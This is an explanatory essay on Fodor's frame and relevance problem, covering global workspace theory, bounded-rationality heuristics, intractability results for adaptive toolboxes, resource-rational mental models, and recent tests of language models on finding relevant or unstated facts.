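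Fodor held that a process is irrational to the extent that it considers less than all the relevant and available evidence. In *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis*, Dietrich and Fields (1995) take him to require that a rational mind never rely on an arbitrary selection of the evidence that might be relevant. But relevance often becomes clear only afterwards, so no computer could meet this requirement, and they argue that no other physical system could either. They conclude that psychologists should stop measuring intelligence against ideal rationality.

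Fodor has a better answer that doesn't appeal to ideal rationality. The reader in the library still has to choose which three books to read, and people seem to make such choices much better than chance. Samuels's argument shows that a process can draw on any subject and still be fast, but not how it selects the right information. Heuristics are one attempt to explain that selection.

### Specialists and a shared workspace

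Shanahan and Baars think Fodor was misled by picturing a single process going through a list. They describe Dennett's robot, which considers each irrelevant implication before ignoring it, as absurdly designed. They propose distributing the work among many specialist processes that run at the same time and compete for access to a shared workspace. The workspace then broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. This is the architecture of global workspace theory, which Baars had developed as an account of consciousness.

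Their example is an inkblot that resembles an elephant. A central process might test whether it is a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In the workspace model, a specialist process constantly checks for elephant shapes. It responds to the inkblot and gets its information into the workspace, without a central process having to work through the alternatives.

Shanahan and Baars also discuss programs that find analogies, since Fodor regarded analogy as the extreme case. MAC/FAC (short for "many are called, few are chosen") uses a fast filter to select a few promising cases from memory, then compares those carefully. Another program, ARCS, needs time proportional to n²m⁴ in the worst case, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the size of the largest case. Ten times as many cases can therefore take a hundred times as long. Shanahan and Baars admit that ARCS gives their proposal only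 modest support, because the problem concerns very large n. They prefer LISA, which searches memory in parallel but works out each analogy piece by piece.

They cite brain imaging as evidence for the theory. In one study, words activated only visual word areas when people saw them without awareness, but also activated much of the parietal and frontal cortex when people saw them consciously. This is good evidence that the brain broadcasts some information widely, but it doesn't show that the brain selects the right information to broadcast.

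Fodor could object that this model may miss facts that matter only in combination. In one version, each specialist rates its own relevance with a number, and the one with the highest number gets into the workspace. Suppose one specialist has the length of the robot's drill bit and another has the depth of the gas pipe. Both may get low numbers because neither fact is alarming by itself. If the length of the drill bit is already in the workspace, the broadcast helps by reaching the specialist with information about the pipe, which can then respond. But if a danger depends on five facts that each seem harmless, as parity depends on several binary digits together, none of them may ever get in. Parallel processing cannot keep up with a search through combinations either, because each added belief doubles their number. Since 2³⁰ is about a billion, a billion processors can handle only about 30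 more beliefs than one processor can in the same time.

### Everyday thought and science

Pinker objects that Fodor's analogy between everyday thinking and science compares one person's common sense with what the whole scientific community has achieved over thousands of years. Common sense achieves far less, so the supposed gap between human thought and computational models may be an illusion. Carruthers adds that science is public and social, relies on books and records, and changes over months, years or centuries, while people often think in seconds or minutes without any such support.

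*Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition* attributes misunderstandings about the analogy to a failure to distinguish types of theories of scientific inference. For instance, a theory of when evidence supports a hypothesis need not describe how any scientist thinks. Even if Quine was right that hypotheses are tested together, a scientist may examine only a few of them at a time.

Fodor's analogy between science and everyday thought still has some merit, though not quite in the form he gave it. A driver whose car won't start may think within a minute of the cold night, the door that a child left open, and the cheap petrol from the day before. As in science, nobody could have listed all the possible causes in advance. But the driver doesn't have to compare each explanation with everything else they believe. So the analogy supports the claim that everyday thought is isotropic better than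 the claim that it has the Quinean property. Isotropy is enough to raise the relevance problem, but it doesn't show that an ordinary thinker must survey all their beliefs.

### A missing cause

Language models now provide strong evidence that computation can use information from very different subjects, since they are computer programs that can answer a question involving botany, plumbing and tax law within seconds. But a reasoner can combine many subjects quickly and still omit a consideration that would change the answer.

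Suppose a doctor's network includes only two possible causes of a patient's rash, and gives measles a probability of 90% and scarlet fever 10%. The patient has also just started taking a drug, which is as likely to have caused the rash as the two diseases put together. If only one of the three caused it, the probability of measles is 45%. A faster computer would produce the original figures sooner, and a more exact method would add decimal places, but neither would produce the 45% figure until somebody added the drug to the network.

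## Replies from bounded rationality: heuristics, costs and stopping rules

The doctor in that example never thought of the drug, but doctors identify most rashes correctly without considering every possible cause. Researchers who study bounded rationality, which is reasoning with limited time, knowledge and computing power, start from successes like these. They reply to Fodor that a rational person doesn't need to consider everything relevant, and that someone who tried to would get very little done.

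### Good enough

In the classical theory of rational choice, a person surveys every option, estimates the probability and value of each possible outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. In the 1950s Simon proposed that people usually satisfice instead. As Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) describe it in *Homo Heuristicus*, a person sets an aspiration level, takes the first option that meets it, and stops looking.

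Suppose someone wants a flat that costs at most £1,000 a month and is within half an hour of work, and one flat in five meets both conditions. On average, it will take them five viewings to find one. To be sure of finding the best of 200 flats, they would have to view all 200, and by then somebody else would probably have rented it. If twenty viewings produce nothing, they can lower their aspirations.

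Simon thought people satisfice partly because many tasks are too hard for anyone, as well as because their own minds are weak. Chess, for instance, has an optimal strategy that neither a grandmaster nor a computer can work out.

Satisficing gives a tenant a rule for when to stop viewing flats, but not for what to check in each one. A tenant who checks only the rent and the commute may end up living above a nightclub. They could also require a quiet flat, but only if they thought of noise. Someone therefore has to decide which features are relevant before setting an aspiration level.

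### Effect against effort

Sperber and Wilson's fuller account covers what people attend to as well as when they stop. They define "relevance" as the usefulness of a piece of information to a particular person at a particular time. Information is more relevant the more it lets the person settle or revise beliefs, which is its cognitive effect, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. The probabilistic definition of relevance does not include effort, so the two definitions can give different results.

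They imagine someone with a ticket for a lottery whose prizes are $10, $500 and $1,000. The person might receive any of three messages:

- you have won $500;
- you have won $10, $500 or $1,000;
- exactly one of these is true: you have not won $500; the square root of 2207 is not 49.

The message that announces only the $500 is more relevant than the one that lists all three prizes, because it implies everything in the longer message and is no harder to understand. The message about the square root has the same effects as the $500 announcement, but it is less relevant in Sperber and Wilson's sense because it takes more effort. The person has to work out that 49 × 49 is 2401, so it is true that the square root of 2207 is not 49. The other statement must then be false, which means the person has won $500.

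Nobody can compare every combination of new information and old beliefs to find the most relevant, and the effort of comparing them would cancel the benefit. Sperber and Wilson suggest that when people can't tell what they will learn, they should attend to whatever is easiest to notice and interpret it using whatever comes most readily to mind. This works only if what is easy to notice and recall tends to be relevant, which evolution and learning make more likely. People tend to notice sudden noises more than constant ones, approaching objects more than receding ones, and faces more than feet, and someone who sees a snake easily recalls what they know about snakes.

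Sperber and Wilson also have an answer to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking. A person usually has several lines of thought under way, which draw on the same limited mental resources. The mind could put more effort into a line of thought whose effects are growing and, after a short grace period, less into one whose effects are shrinking. It wouldn't need to calculate the effort or the effects, just as a walker can feel a slope getting steeper without measuring it. Sperber and Wilson admit that this would keep many useless thoughts going for too long and cut off others that had great potential.

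How serious that is depends on why the returns have fallen. A person looking over a used car may find a bald tyre and a dented door in the first five minutes, and nothing in the next ten. If they stop there, they may have found everything wrong with the car, or they may have missed rust because they didn't lift the carpet. They would expect to find nothing in those ten minutes in either case.

Sperber and Wilson also argue against Fodor's standard of rationality, which requires a person to use all the evidence that is relevant and available. Their cook, who chose osso buco without recalling Granny's remark about veal, fell short of it. But they ask why the standard should apply only to what is in the cook's memory. Grandpa knows whether Granny has already had veal this week, and libraries contain a great deal about veal. Someone who consulted every such source before forming a belief would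 form very few beliefs, and some of those would still be false. This argument against Fodor's standard is convincing, but in making it Sperber and Wilson concede that the cook may have missed the fact that mattered most.

### Take the best

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, turned Simon's idea into a testable procedure they called "take the best". A person uses it to guess from facts in memory which of two things is greater, such as which of two towns has more inhabitants.

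A person using the take-the-best heuristic tries facts, called cues, in order of validity. The validity of the cue "has a football team in the top division" is calculated from all the pairs of towns in which only one has such a team. If the town with the team is the larger in 90% of these pairs, the cue's validity is 0.9. The following table gives an invented example of one person's knowledge of four towns, with validities in brackets.

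| | Town A | Town B | Town C | Town D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has heard of it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Top-division team (0.9) | yes | no | unknown | unknown |
| University (0.8) | no | yes | no | unknown |
| Main-line station (0.7) | no | no | yes | unknown |
| Regional capital (0.6) | no | no | yes | unknown |

The procedure has four steps:

1. If the person has heard of only one of the towns, choose that one. If they have heard of neither, guess.
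2. Otherwise, look up the most valid cue not yet tried.
3. If one town has a "yes" for this cue and the other doesn't, choose the town with the "yes" and stop.
4. If not, go back to step 2, and guess if there are no cues left.

Between A and D, the person chooses A because they have never heard of D. Between A and B, they choose A after a single cue, the football team. Between B and C, the football cue doesn't help, since B has no team and the person doesn't know whether C has one. The next cue is the university, which B has and C doesn't, so they choose B and stop. They never consider the station or regional capital cues, although both favour C.

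Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each town, would choose C by two to one. Multiple regression estimates a weight for each cue from data and adds up the weights in favour of each town. If the weights were 8, 4, 2 and 1, B would score 4 and C would score 3, so regression would also choose B. When each weight is larger than all the lower ones combined, as here, lower cues can never overturn a higher one, and someone who knows all the facts loses nothing by stopping early.

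In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared the three methods on 20 sets of real data. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data, then tested it on the other half. The average results were:

| | Cues looked up | Correct on data used for fitting | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
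| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the data used to fit it and the least accurate on the rest, though the differences were small. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences at talks how take-the-best would do against regression, experienced decision theorists expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse, and nobody guessed that it would win.

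Regression is a fairly simple rival, so in 2003 Nick Chater and colleagues tested take the best against a neural network and other more powerful methods, using the populations of German cities. Take the best did at least as well as the others when the methods had learned from 40% of the cities or fewer, but worse when they had learned from more. Brighton later pointed out that the test included the cities used for learning, which favours methods that memorise. When he tested only on new cities, take the best did better than the others at every sample size.

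### Why ignoring information can help

Part of the explanation is a standard result in statistics. If someone repeatedly estimates a quantity from different samples, the average squared error has three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the average estimate is from the truth. Variance is how much the estimates differ from one sample to the next, and noise is the unpredictable error that no method can remove.

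For example, suppose the true temperature of a room is 20 degrees. One person always guesses 19, which gives a bias of −1, no variance, and a squared error of 1. Another person averages readings from a thermometer that is right on average but has a variance of 6. The average of n readings has no bias and a variance of 6/n, so its expected squared error is also 6/n. With three readings, that error is 2, twice the error of always guessing 19. With six readings the two methods do equally well, and with twelve the average does better, with an error of 0.5.

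Gigerenzer and Brighton show the same effect with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted curves of increasing flexibility to random samples of 30 days. The more flexible curves matched the sample better, but a fairly simple curve, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the temperatures on other days. More flexible curves had fitted random variation in the sample.

They think the take-the-best heuristic succeeds for a similar reason. It ranks each cue on its own and ignores dependencies between cues, which are hard to estimate reliably from a small sample. They compared it with a "greedy" version that ranks each cue by how well it does on the cases that earlier cues leave undecided. The greedy version fits known data better but usually predicts new data less well, though it predicted better in one of two artificial environments. So whether ignoring these dependencies improves prediction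 depends on the environment.

These results refute the assumption that a person who uses less of the available information must do worse. But somebody had already found the relevant cues before the contests began. Ten of the 20 data sets came from a regression textbook, and the data sets had an average of 7.7 cues that researchers had thought worth recording. Such contests can show that most cues on a good list are dispensable, but they can't explain how anyone compiled it.

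Catching a ball is a stronger case, because nobody gives the player a list of what to consider. Where the ball lands depends on its speed, its spin, the wind and air resistance. But once the ball is high in the air, the player can ignore all of these by watching it and running so that the angle of gaze stays constant. If a gust of wind changes the angle, the player adjusts without thinking about the wind. The player can therefore track one variable instead of many. But that variable doesn't reflect everything relevant, such as a fence in the player's path.

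### Drawing the boundary

Programmers had used shortcuts of this kind long before psychologists tested them on people. Drew McDermott called one of them the "sleeping dog" strategy. A robot updates the parts of its database that describe what its action changed and leaves the rest alone. After taking a cup out of the cupboard, it updates the cup's location and the cupboard's contents without checking whether the cup holds a spoon.

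Fodor replied that such strategies presuppose what they are supposed to explain, because somebody has already decided that the action concerns cups and cupboards rather than spoons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts his point, appealing to human limitations may justify some boundary on what a reasoner considers, but it leaves open how to draw it.

His further objection applies even to a mind with plenty of good heuristics. The take-the-best heuristic suits a guess about towns, and watching the angle of gaze suits a ball in the air. To pick the right one for a task, a person needs to know which features of the task matter. If they use another heuristic to choose the first, they need a way to choose that one as well, and so on.

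This regress is less serious than it looks, because people don't have to choose every heuristic by reasoning; a few features of a situation can trigger one automatically. The sight of a ball overhead may be enough to start a player running, as a puff of air makes people blink. These features occasionally trigger the wrong heuristic, but defenders of heuristics expect this. Fodor's objection would be decisive only against someone who claimed that people always select the right heuristic.

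His complaint about the boundary is harder to answer. Heuristics easily explain how a search can take little computation, but not why people's searches usually turn up something useful. In most successful programs, the programmer worked out beforehand what would be useful.

When psychologists discover that a task they have ascribed to people is intractable, they often say that people perform it with heuristics. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject this kind of explanation and recommend revising the description of the task instead. That seems good advice here. If people find some of what is relevant, quickly and fallibly, then "finding what is relevant" is the wrong description of their task, and psychologists still have to describe which relevant things people find and which they miss.

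Part of such a description may be that memory is organised helpfully. Sperber and Wilson rely on the common view that people store information in chunks, so that facts likely to matter together come to mind together. Someone planning a picnic thinks of blankets, wasps and the weather forecast without searching for them, because these have gone together before. This organisation explains more than the low effort of heuristics does, but it explains success only where the useful connections resemble old ones. Before anyone had thought of electricity as a flow, thinking about wires would not have brought plumbing to mind.

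### Fitting the toolbox to the world

Todd and Gigerenzer, in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, describe the mind as having an "adaptive toolbox" of simple heuristics, which give accurate answers by exploiting the structure of the environments where people use them. On this view, evolution and learning have fitted the heuristics to their tasks. Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018), in *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, proved that this fitting is NP-hard, as is exact inference in Bayesian networks.

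In *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019) set out the problem and extended the proof. In their version, an environment is a collection of situations, each with certain events present and certain actions that are satisfactory. A heuristic is an ordered list of rules of the form "if this event is present (or absent), do that", with a default action at the end. A toolbox contains several heuristics and a further list for choosing among them. The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size that selects a satisfactory action in at least some minimum proportion of situations.

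A simpler puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. A guard learning when to raise the alarm can remember only ten of 50 possible warning signs. Each kind of danger comes with several of the signs, and the guard wants to choose ten so that every danger comes with at least one of them. There are about 10 billion ways to choose ten signs from 50, and about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 from 100. No known method solves every puzzle of this kind much faster than searching through combinations. The proof by Rich and colleagues uses a closely related puzzle, in which the task is to choose a few points in a network so that every other point is next to at least one of them.

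No fast procedure can find a good enough toolbox in every environment that has one, unless every problem in NP has a fast solution. Rich and colleagues proved this for any minimum score above zero. It holds even if the toolbox contains only one heuristic. It also holds when the toolbox was well adapted and the environment then changes by only one event, situation or action at a time. A small change in the environment can require a complete rearrangement of the toolbox, so a process that makes only small improvements can get stuck.

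Rich and colleagues argue that luck doesn't explain how evolution found successful heuristics, because an explanation should describe a process that tends to produce the result. They compare the appeal to luck to seeing a coin land tails 100 times in a row and explaining it as the luck of a fair coin. They are also unimpressed by the many examples of successful heuristics, because researchers chose both the task and the environment in those examples. An intelligent person can easily find a heuristic that suits a chosen environment, but this doesn't show that evolution could have found it.

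Other theories have the same difficulty. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) proved similar results for minds made entirely of modules and for minds that balance the quality of their decisions against the cost of computing them. The result does not apply to the classical mind that always maximises expected value, because evolution would need to find only one short program that searches exhaustively. But running that program is intractable, so the difficulty shifts from evolution back to the thinker.

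These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method that works in every environment, but many environments may be easy. For instance, if there are only two possible actions and exactly one is right in each situation, always taking the one that is right more often succeeds at least half the time. Rich and colleagues accept this, but they want defenders of the toolbox to say which features of the real world make the fitting feasible, instead of assuming that evolution achieved it.

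### Track records and friendly worlds

Cognition and Culture's *A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance*, an online discussion begun by Brian Malley, suggests one way the fitting might work. Malley asked how a mind could give priority to the inferences with the greatest effects when it has to make an inference to discover its effects. His solution was to use past effects as a guide, following a design by the computer scientist John Holland. In Holland's system, rules compete, and each has a strength that reflects how much it has contributed to success. Stronger rules tend to go first. Each rule also passes some of its strength back to the earlier rules that enabled it, so a useful early step gets credit for a later success.

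Olivier Morin pointed out that a new rule has no record, so a mind that relied only on records would never try it. Trying rules at random now and then would solve this, but most of those trials would be wasted. Jean-Baptiste André added that natural selection has a similar effect over generations, because organisms whose brains gave priority to useful inferences left more descendants. Sperber agreed that evolution and individual development could both favour relevance, but he thought no single mechanism was responsible and called the suggestions so far about how this happens "rather vague".

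The theorems also apply to learning and evolution, because they cover any process that can be simulated on a computer, whether it takes a lifetime or a million years. If learning and evolution succeed, it is because the tasks they face can be solved. In the 2020 paper, Rich and colleagues suggest that the world may be "friendly", in that it tends to present such tasks. They also guess that evolution only partly determined people's strategies and left people able to configure their own.

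In the guard's puzzle, a friendly world might be one where every danger comes with 25 of the 50 signs. Ten signs picked at random would then miss a given danger only about three times in 10,000, so the guard would hardly need to choose between them. Much of everyday life has this kind of redundancy. Large towns, for example, tend to have universities, stations and football teams. Many different short lists of cues therefore work about equally well, and people can find a good one without an exhaustive search.

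But a guard who checks ten of the 50 signs at random will miss a danger that has only one sign 80% of the time. A guard who has met only dangers with many signs will reasonably think that checking ten is enough.

People also cannot know in advance that a heuristic will suit its environment. A rule that uses football teams as a sign of a town's size does well where large towns have teams, but would do badly in a country where only small towns had them. *The roots of rationality* makes the general point that adaptive behaviour requires a match between agents and their environment. That match depends on what the environment is like, and people find out from experience whether it exists.

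### A good record

Bounded rationality therefore gives a good reply to one of Fodor's arguments. People can think well without surveying everything they believe, and the success of simple rules gives some idea of how. But bounded rationality doesn't provide a way to certify that a set of variables is complete, and its defenders don't claim that it does. Showing that a set is complete takes different evidence from showing that people can think well without a full survey.

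Suppose a doctor diagnoses rashes with a rule that uses three cues and leaves out drugs as a possible cause. In a typical year the doctor sees 1,000 patients with rashes, and the rule is right for all but the ten whose rash comes from a drug, so it is right 99% of the time. This is an excellent record, and a doctor who considered every conceivable cause would see far fewer patients and might do no better on the ones they saw. But the rule is wrong for every patient whose rash comes from a drug, and the doctor could use it for decades, with the same success, without learning what those patients have in common.

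Then a new drug becomes popular, and it causes 300 of the next 1,000 rashes. If the rule does as well as before on the other 700, it is now right only 70% of the time. The old record was good evidence that the rule would work for patients like the earlier ones, but much weaker evidence that the three cues covered everything that mattered, because drugs had mattered in one case in a hundred all along.

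## Building a small model for each problem: experiments with people and language models

The doctor in that example uses the same three cues for every patient. A more flexible doctor would choose which variables to consider for each patient, including drugs when a patient mentions a new prescription and ignoring them otherwise. Some psychologists and computer scientists think that people reason like this in general. They propose that people build a small model for each question they face, and include a variable only if the gain in accuracy is worth the extra effort.

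### Mary's gloves

Icard and Goodman (2015), in *A Resource-Rational Approach to the Causal Frame Problem*, make the trade-off exact. They treat a person's causal knowledge as a Bayesian network far too large to compute with, and ask which part of it the person should use. Let P be the probabilities that the full network gives for the possible answers, and P* the probabilities from a smaller network with some variables left out. The best small network is the one that minimises

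KL(P || P*) + c(P*).

Here c(P*) is the cost of computing with the small network, for instance a fixed charge per variable. KL is the information lost by using it, in bits:

KL(P || P*) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / P*(x)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers x. It is zero when the two networks agree.

In their example, Mary is wearing cycling gloves, and the question is whether she has her bicycle with her. She may be wearing them because she is going cycling, or because she lost her usual pair. Suppose each has a 50% chance of being true, independently of the other. Either would make her certain to wear the cycling gloves, and going cycling would make her certain to bring the bicycle. There is also a 5% chance that she wears the gloves for no particular reason, and a 5% chance that she brings the bicycle for no particular reason. The full network then gives a 67% probability that she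 has the bicycle, while a network that leaves out the lost gloves gives 95.5%, a loss of 0.59 bits.

Suppose instead that the chance of cycling is 30%, the chance of lost gloves is 10%, and the causal links are weaker. Leaving out the lost gloves then moves the answer only from 44% to 52%, a loss of about 0.02 bits. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per variable, the lost gloves are worth including in the earlier case but not in this one. Over more than seven million settings of the probabilities, the average loss was 0.06 bits.

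Dropping a variable can even pay when thinking is free. Imagine someone who doesn't work out which answer is likelier but makes a single guess, saying "yes" as often as their network makes "yes" probable. In the 67% case, their chance of being right with the full network is

0.673 × 0.673 + 0.327 × 0.327 ≈ 0.56,

and with the small one it is

0.673 × 0.955 + 0.327 × 0.045 ≈ 0.66.

The small network exaggerates the probability of the likelier answer. Its advantage depends on this way of guessing, since someone who instead always gave the likelier answer would be right 67% of the time with either network.

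Icard and Goodman compare their formula with a known pattern in people's mistakes. People often ignore other possible causes when they predict an effect from a cause, but much less often when they work back from an effect to its cause. For a reasoner who calculates probabilities exactly, ignoring another cause loses about 0.36 bits on average in prediction and 0.9 or more in diagnosis, so people neglect causes where it does less harm. The match is loose, because for someone who makes single guesses, ignoring a cause does more harm in prediction than in diagnosis, and in other experiments people neglected causes even when this made their predictions badly wrong.

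The formula determines which small network is best, but people can't be using it to find that network. To calculate the loss, a person would need the full network's answer, and would then have no use for a small network. Icard and Goodman acknowledge this, calling their analysis a "god's eye" view. The formula also measures loss only against what the person already knows. If Mary is in fact trying on the gloves as a present for her sister, but the full network doesn't include that possibility, leaving it out of the small network doesn't increase the measured loss.

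### Seven obstacles

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, tested whether people simplify as well as a formula of this kind recommends. In their main experiment, 161 people each steered a blue dot through twelve mazes on a screen. Every maze had seven movable obstacles, in new positions each time, and players could see all of them from the start. A player could plan a route with all seven in mind, or with only two. Ho and colleagues gave each simplified maze a value:

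value = usefulness of the resulting plan − number of obstacles included.

The player plans with the simplified maze but carries out the plan in the real one. Someone who plans to drag a coffee table across a room without thinking about the couch may back into it. If hitting an obstacle would waste six moves and keeping it in mind takes effort equivalent to one move, the obstacle is worth including.

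After each maze, players rated how aware they had been of each obstacle, and they gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the formula included. In some later mazes, an obstacle far from the best route made that route the best by blocking another. Players then had to say which of two places had held an obstacle. A version of the formula with fitted parameters accounted for 87% of the variation in how accurately they remembered different obstacles.

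Players might simply remember whatever catches the eye, or whatever they pass on the way. To check this, Ho and colleagues showed other people the same mazes for the same length of time without asking them to plan. Another group followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier player's route. The formula still helped predict the planners' memories after accounting for what these groups remembered.

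So people are sensible about which obstacles they ignore, but this doesn't explain how they choose them. A computer could try all 128 subsets of seven obstacles, but a much larger maze would have too many to try. Checking obstacles one at a time can also fail, as with the light switches, because two obstacles may matter only because together they block both short routes. Ho and colleagues left the question for later work, and Castanheira (2025), in *How attention shapes simplified mental representations*, describes the answer as still unknown. One possible answer is spatial attention, which *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* adds to the formula to test whether the closeness and layout of obstacles affect which ones people include.

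The mazes also showed every obstacle on the screen, so a player could choose to leave one out but could not fail to think of it.

### From everything known to a short program

Most questions don't come with such a display. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, studied how people answer questions about sports tournaments, where injuries, weather, equipment or a bad night's sleep might all matter. Let τ be the question together with the story it comes with, A the answer, and K everything the person knows. An ideal reasoner would work out P(A | τ, K), which would take far too much computation. Wong and colleagues propose that a person retrieves a small part of this knowledge, K′, and builds a model M from it, such that

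P(A | M) ≈ P(A | τ, K′) ≈ P(A | τ, K).

They wrote software that works this way. It uses a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The one they chose was Llama 3.1, in its version with 70 billion adjustable numbers. In one of their stories, Kay wins the first match of a tug-of-war tournament but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits how hard Kay can pull from then on. The software handles the story in five stages:

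1. **Parsing.** The language model translates each sentence and question into a line of code. One line states that Kay pulled a muscle in match 1, although nothing in the code yet defines what pulling a muscle does.
2. **Background.** The language model writes down in English what might matter and how. Stronger athletes pull harder, effort varies between matches, and a pulled muscle is rare but weakens the athlete in later matches.
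3. **Dependencies.** It lists which of these things depend on which. For example, how hard an athlete pulls depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries. The software produces eight versions of the background and the list, has the language model score them, and keeps the best.
4. **Program.** The language model turns the result into a probabilistic program, which makes random choices and so can give a different outcome each time it runs. In Kay's case, each athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls with 70% of their former strength.
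5. **Inference.** The computer runs the program again and again, keeping only the runs that agree with the story. If Kay's team wins the next match in 300 of 1,000 such runs, the answer is 30%.

K is in effect whatever the language model absorbed in training, though it is never written out as a list, and the background stage draws K′ from it. The language model also proposed the 5% and the 70%, which nobody measured. The last stage then treats all the evidence consistently, however the earlier stages arrived at the program.

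### Three experiments with sports stories

Wong and colleagues then compared the software's answers with people's. In a typical story, Peyton plays three matches with a different partner each time and loses all three, which suggests that Peyton is weak. Participants answered eight questions about each story. Some were about lasting strength, others were about something that changes from match to match, such as effort, and two were about who would win a new match. Participants gave five answers to each question, which let them show how unsure they were.

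About 80 people took part in each of the first two experiments, which used 18 stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. In Experiment 1, the stories explained how strength and effort combine to produce a result. In Experiment 2, they named the important variables, but people had to work out how these combine. For Experiment 3, 20 people acted as commentators and added details that would change their own predictions, such as an energy drink or a newcomer's lack of practice. Another 20 people then judged nine stories containing these details.

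The software's average answers generally agreed with people's about as well as one half of the participants agreed with the other half. Wong and colleagues also tested models they had built by hand for each sport, and Llama on its own, answering either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The hand-built models also did well in the first two experiments but couldn't be used in the third because they had no variable for an energy drink. Llama alone matched people about as well as the software did in biathlon, less well in canoe racing, and much less well in the third experiment.

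Llama on its own seems to have given too much weight to surprising results. When an athlete who usually won lost once to a weaker one, it sometimes rated the usual winner as the weaker of the two. People and the probabilistic programs were more likely to treat the loss as a fluke. This suggests that the language model was better at producing considerations than at weighing them together.

The comparison has some gaps. Wong and colleagues did not test newer reasoning models, which they expected to do better both on their own and as part of the software. The software also had help from worked examples from the other two sports, which were included in its instructions. It couldn't handle remarks such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers gave it an example of how to represent before and after. It produced less varied models than people seem to, so its answers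 in Experiments 1 and 2 were more alike than people's.

### What the retrieval step assumes

The result involving the energy drink is the most interesting one for Fodor's argument. The hand-built models are encapsulated, so no amount of computing would let them use a fact about energy drinks. The software could use that fact, and its final calculation still involved only a handful of variables. This is good evidence that a process can be open to facts from almost anywhere without examining all the information it has.

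But the experiment tested this openness only in part. The commentators wrote their remarks because they thought them relevant, and the remarks were then included in the story. The software had to work out how an energy drink affects a tug-of-war, but the story had already mentioned the drink. Wong and colleagues also kept only nine of the 81 remarks, choosing ones about a single athlete and leaving out general ones, such as that it was raining. Experiment 2 comes closer to testing unprompted retrieval, but its story named the main variables and left out only the connections.

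The two approximations in the formula are assumptions that the software doesn't check. The language model scores its own proposals, and the only test of the finished program is whether it runs, so a program that omits an important variable passes as easily as one that includes it. Producing eight versions helps if the omissions are accidental. If each version had an independent 50% chance of missing some factor, the chance that all eight would miss it would be 1 in 256. But the extra versions don't help if they miss the factor because nothing in the language model's training connects it with the question.

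The experiments also score the software on how closely it agrees with people, so it scores better when it overlooks the same factors they do. This is reasonable for a theory of human thought, which ought to reproduce people's oversights, but it means that the close fit does not measure how often K′ contains what matters.

*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) continues this line of work with models that combine sentences and code. These models fit human answers in several kinds of learning task better than specialised models built for each one. The approach depends on every hypothesis being expressible in clear English. This requirement suits most everyday questions, but it would have excluded radioactivity in 1890, when a photographer could not have described it in any language.

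### A city guide with ten facts

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tests how well language models handle the retrieval step itself, using a frame problem task. The model plays a city guide and has to pick out which of ten facts affect the way to the library. The facts include a building about to collapse, a car broken down in the street, mimosa in flower in the park, and a shopping centre giving away ice cream. Then the path by the café closes and the visitor asks to go on to a museum by train, so the model has to reconsider which facts matter. Train delays, for example, were irrelevant to the walk but now affect the journey.

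Oka gave the task five times to each of 12 models, one of them in two versions, and marked the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, and the other large commercial models scored between 41 and 47. Small open models did much worse, and one scored zero every time.

The gap between large and small models is too wide to be due to chance errors in marking. But the test uses a single scenario, and GPT-4o marked all the answers, including its own. The prompt has no map, so there is no correct route to compare the answers with. More importantly, the prompt gives every fact the guide needs in a list of ten. Dennett's R2D1 had no such list and was still sorting through thousands of implications when its bomb exploded.

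### Walking to the car wash

A harder test leaves out the decisive fact. In February 2026 a question spread on social media: the car wash is 50 metres away, should I walk or drive there to wash my car? Most language models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) presents this as a modern case of the frame problem, because the question doesn't state where the car is, but people infer it at once.

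A correct answer to such a question can also mislead, because a model that says "drive" may have realised that the car has to be there, or it may just treat driving as the safer answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions that differ by only a few words. In one pair, the item is either a couch, which is too heavy to carry, or a lamp, which isn't. A model that takes the weight into account should change its answer. The table gives the percentage of answers in which some of the ten models, and human raters, chose the more demanding option, such as driving.

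| | When the hidden requirement applies | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

By this measure the best model was as good as people at telling when a requirement applied. The raters' score is probably a little too high, because their answers also determined which questions went into the test. All ten models made more mistakes by applying a requirement that wasn't there than by missing one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it came fourth overall because it applied some that weren't there.

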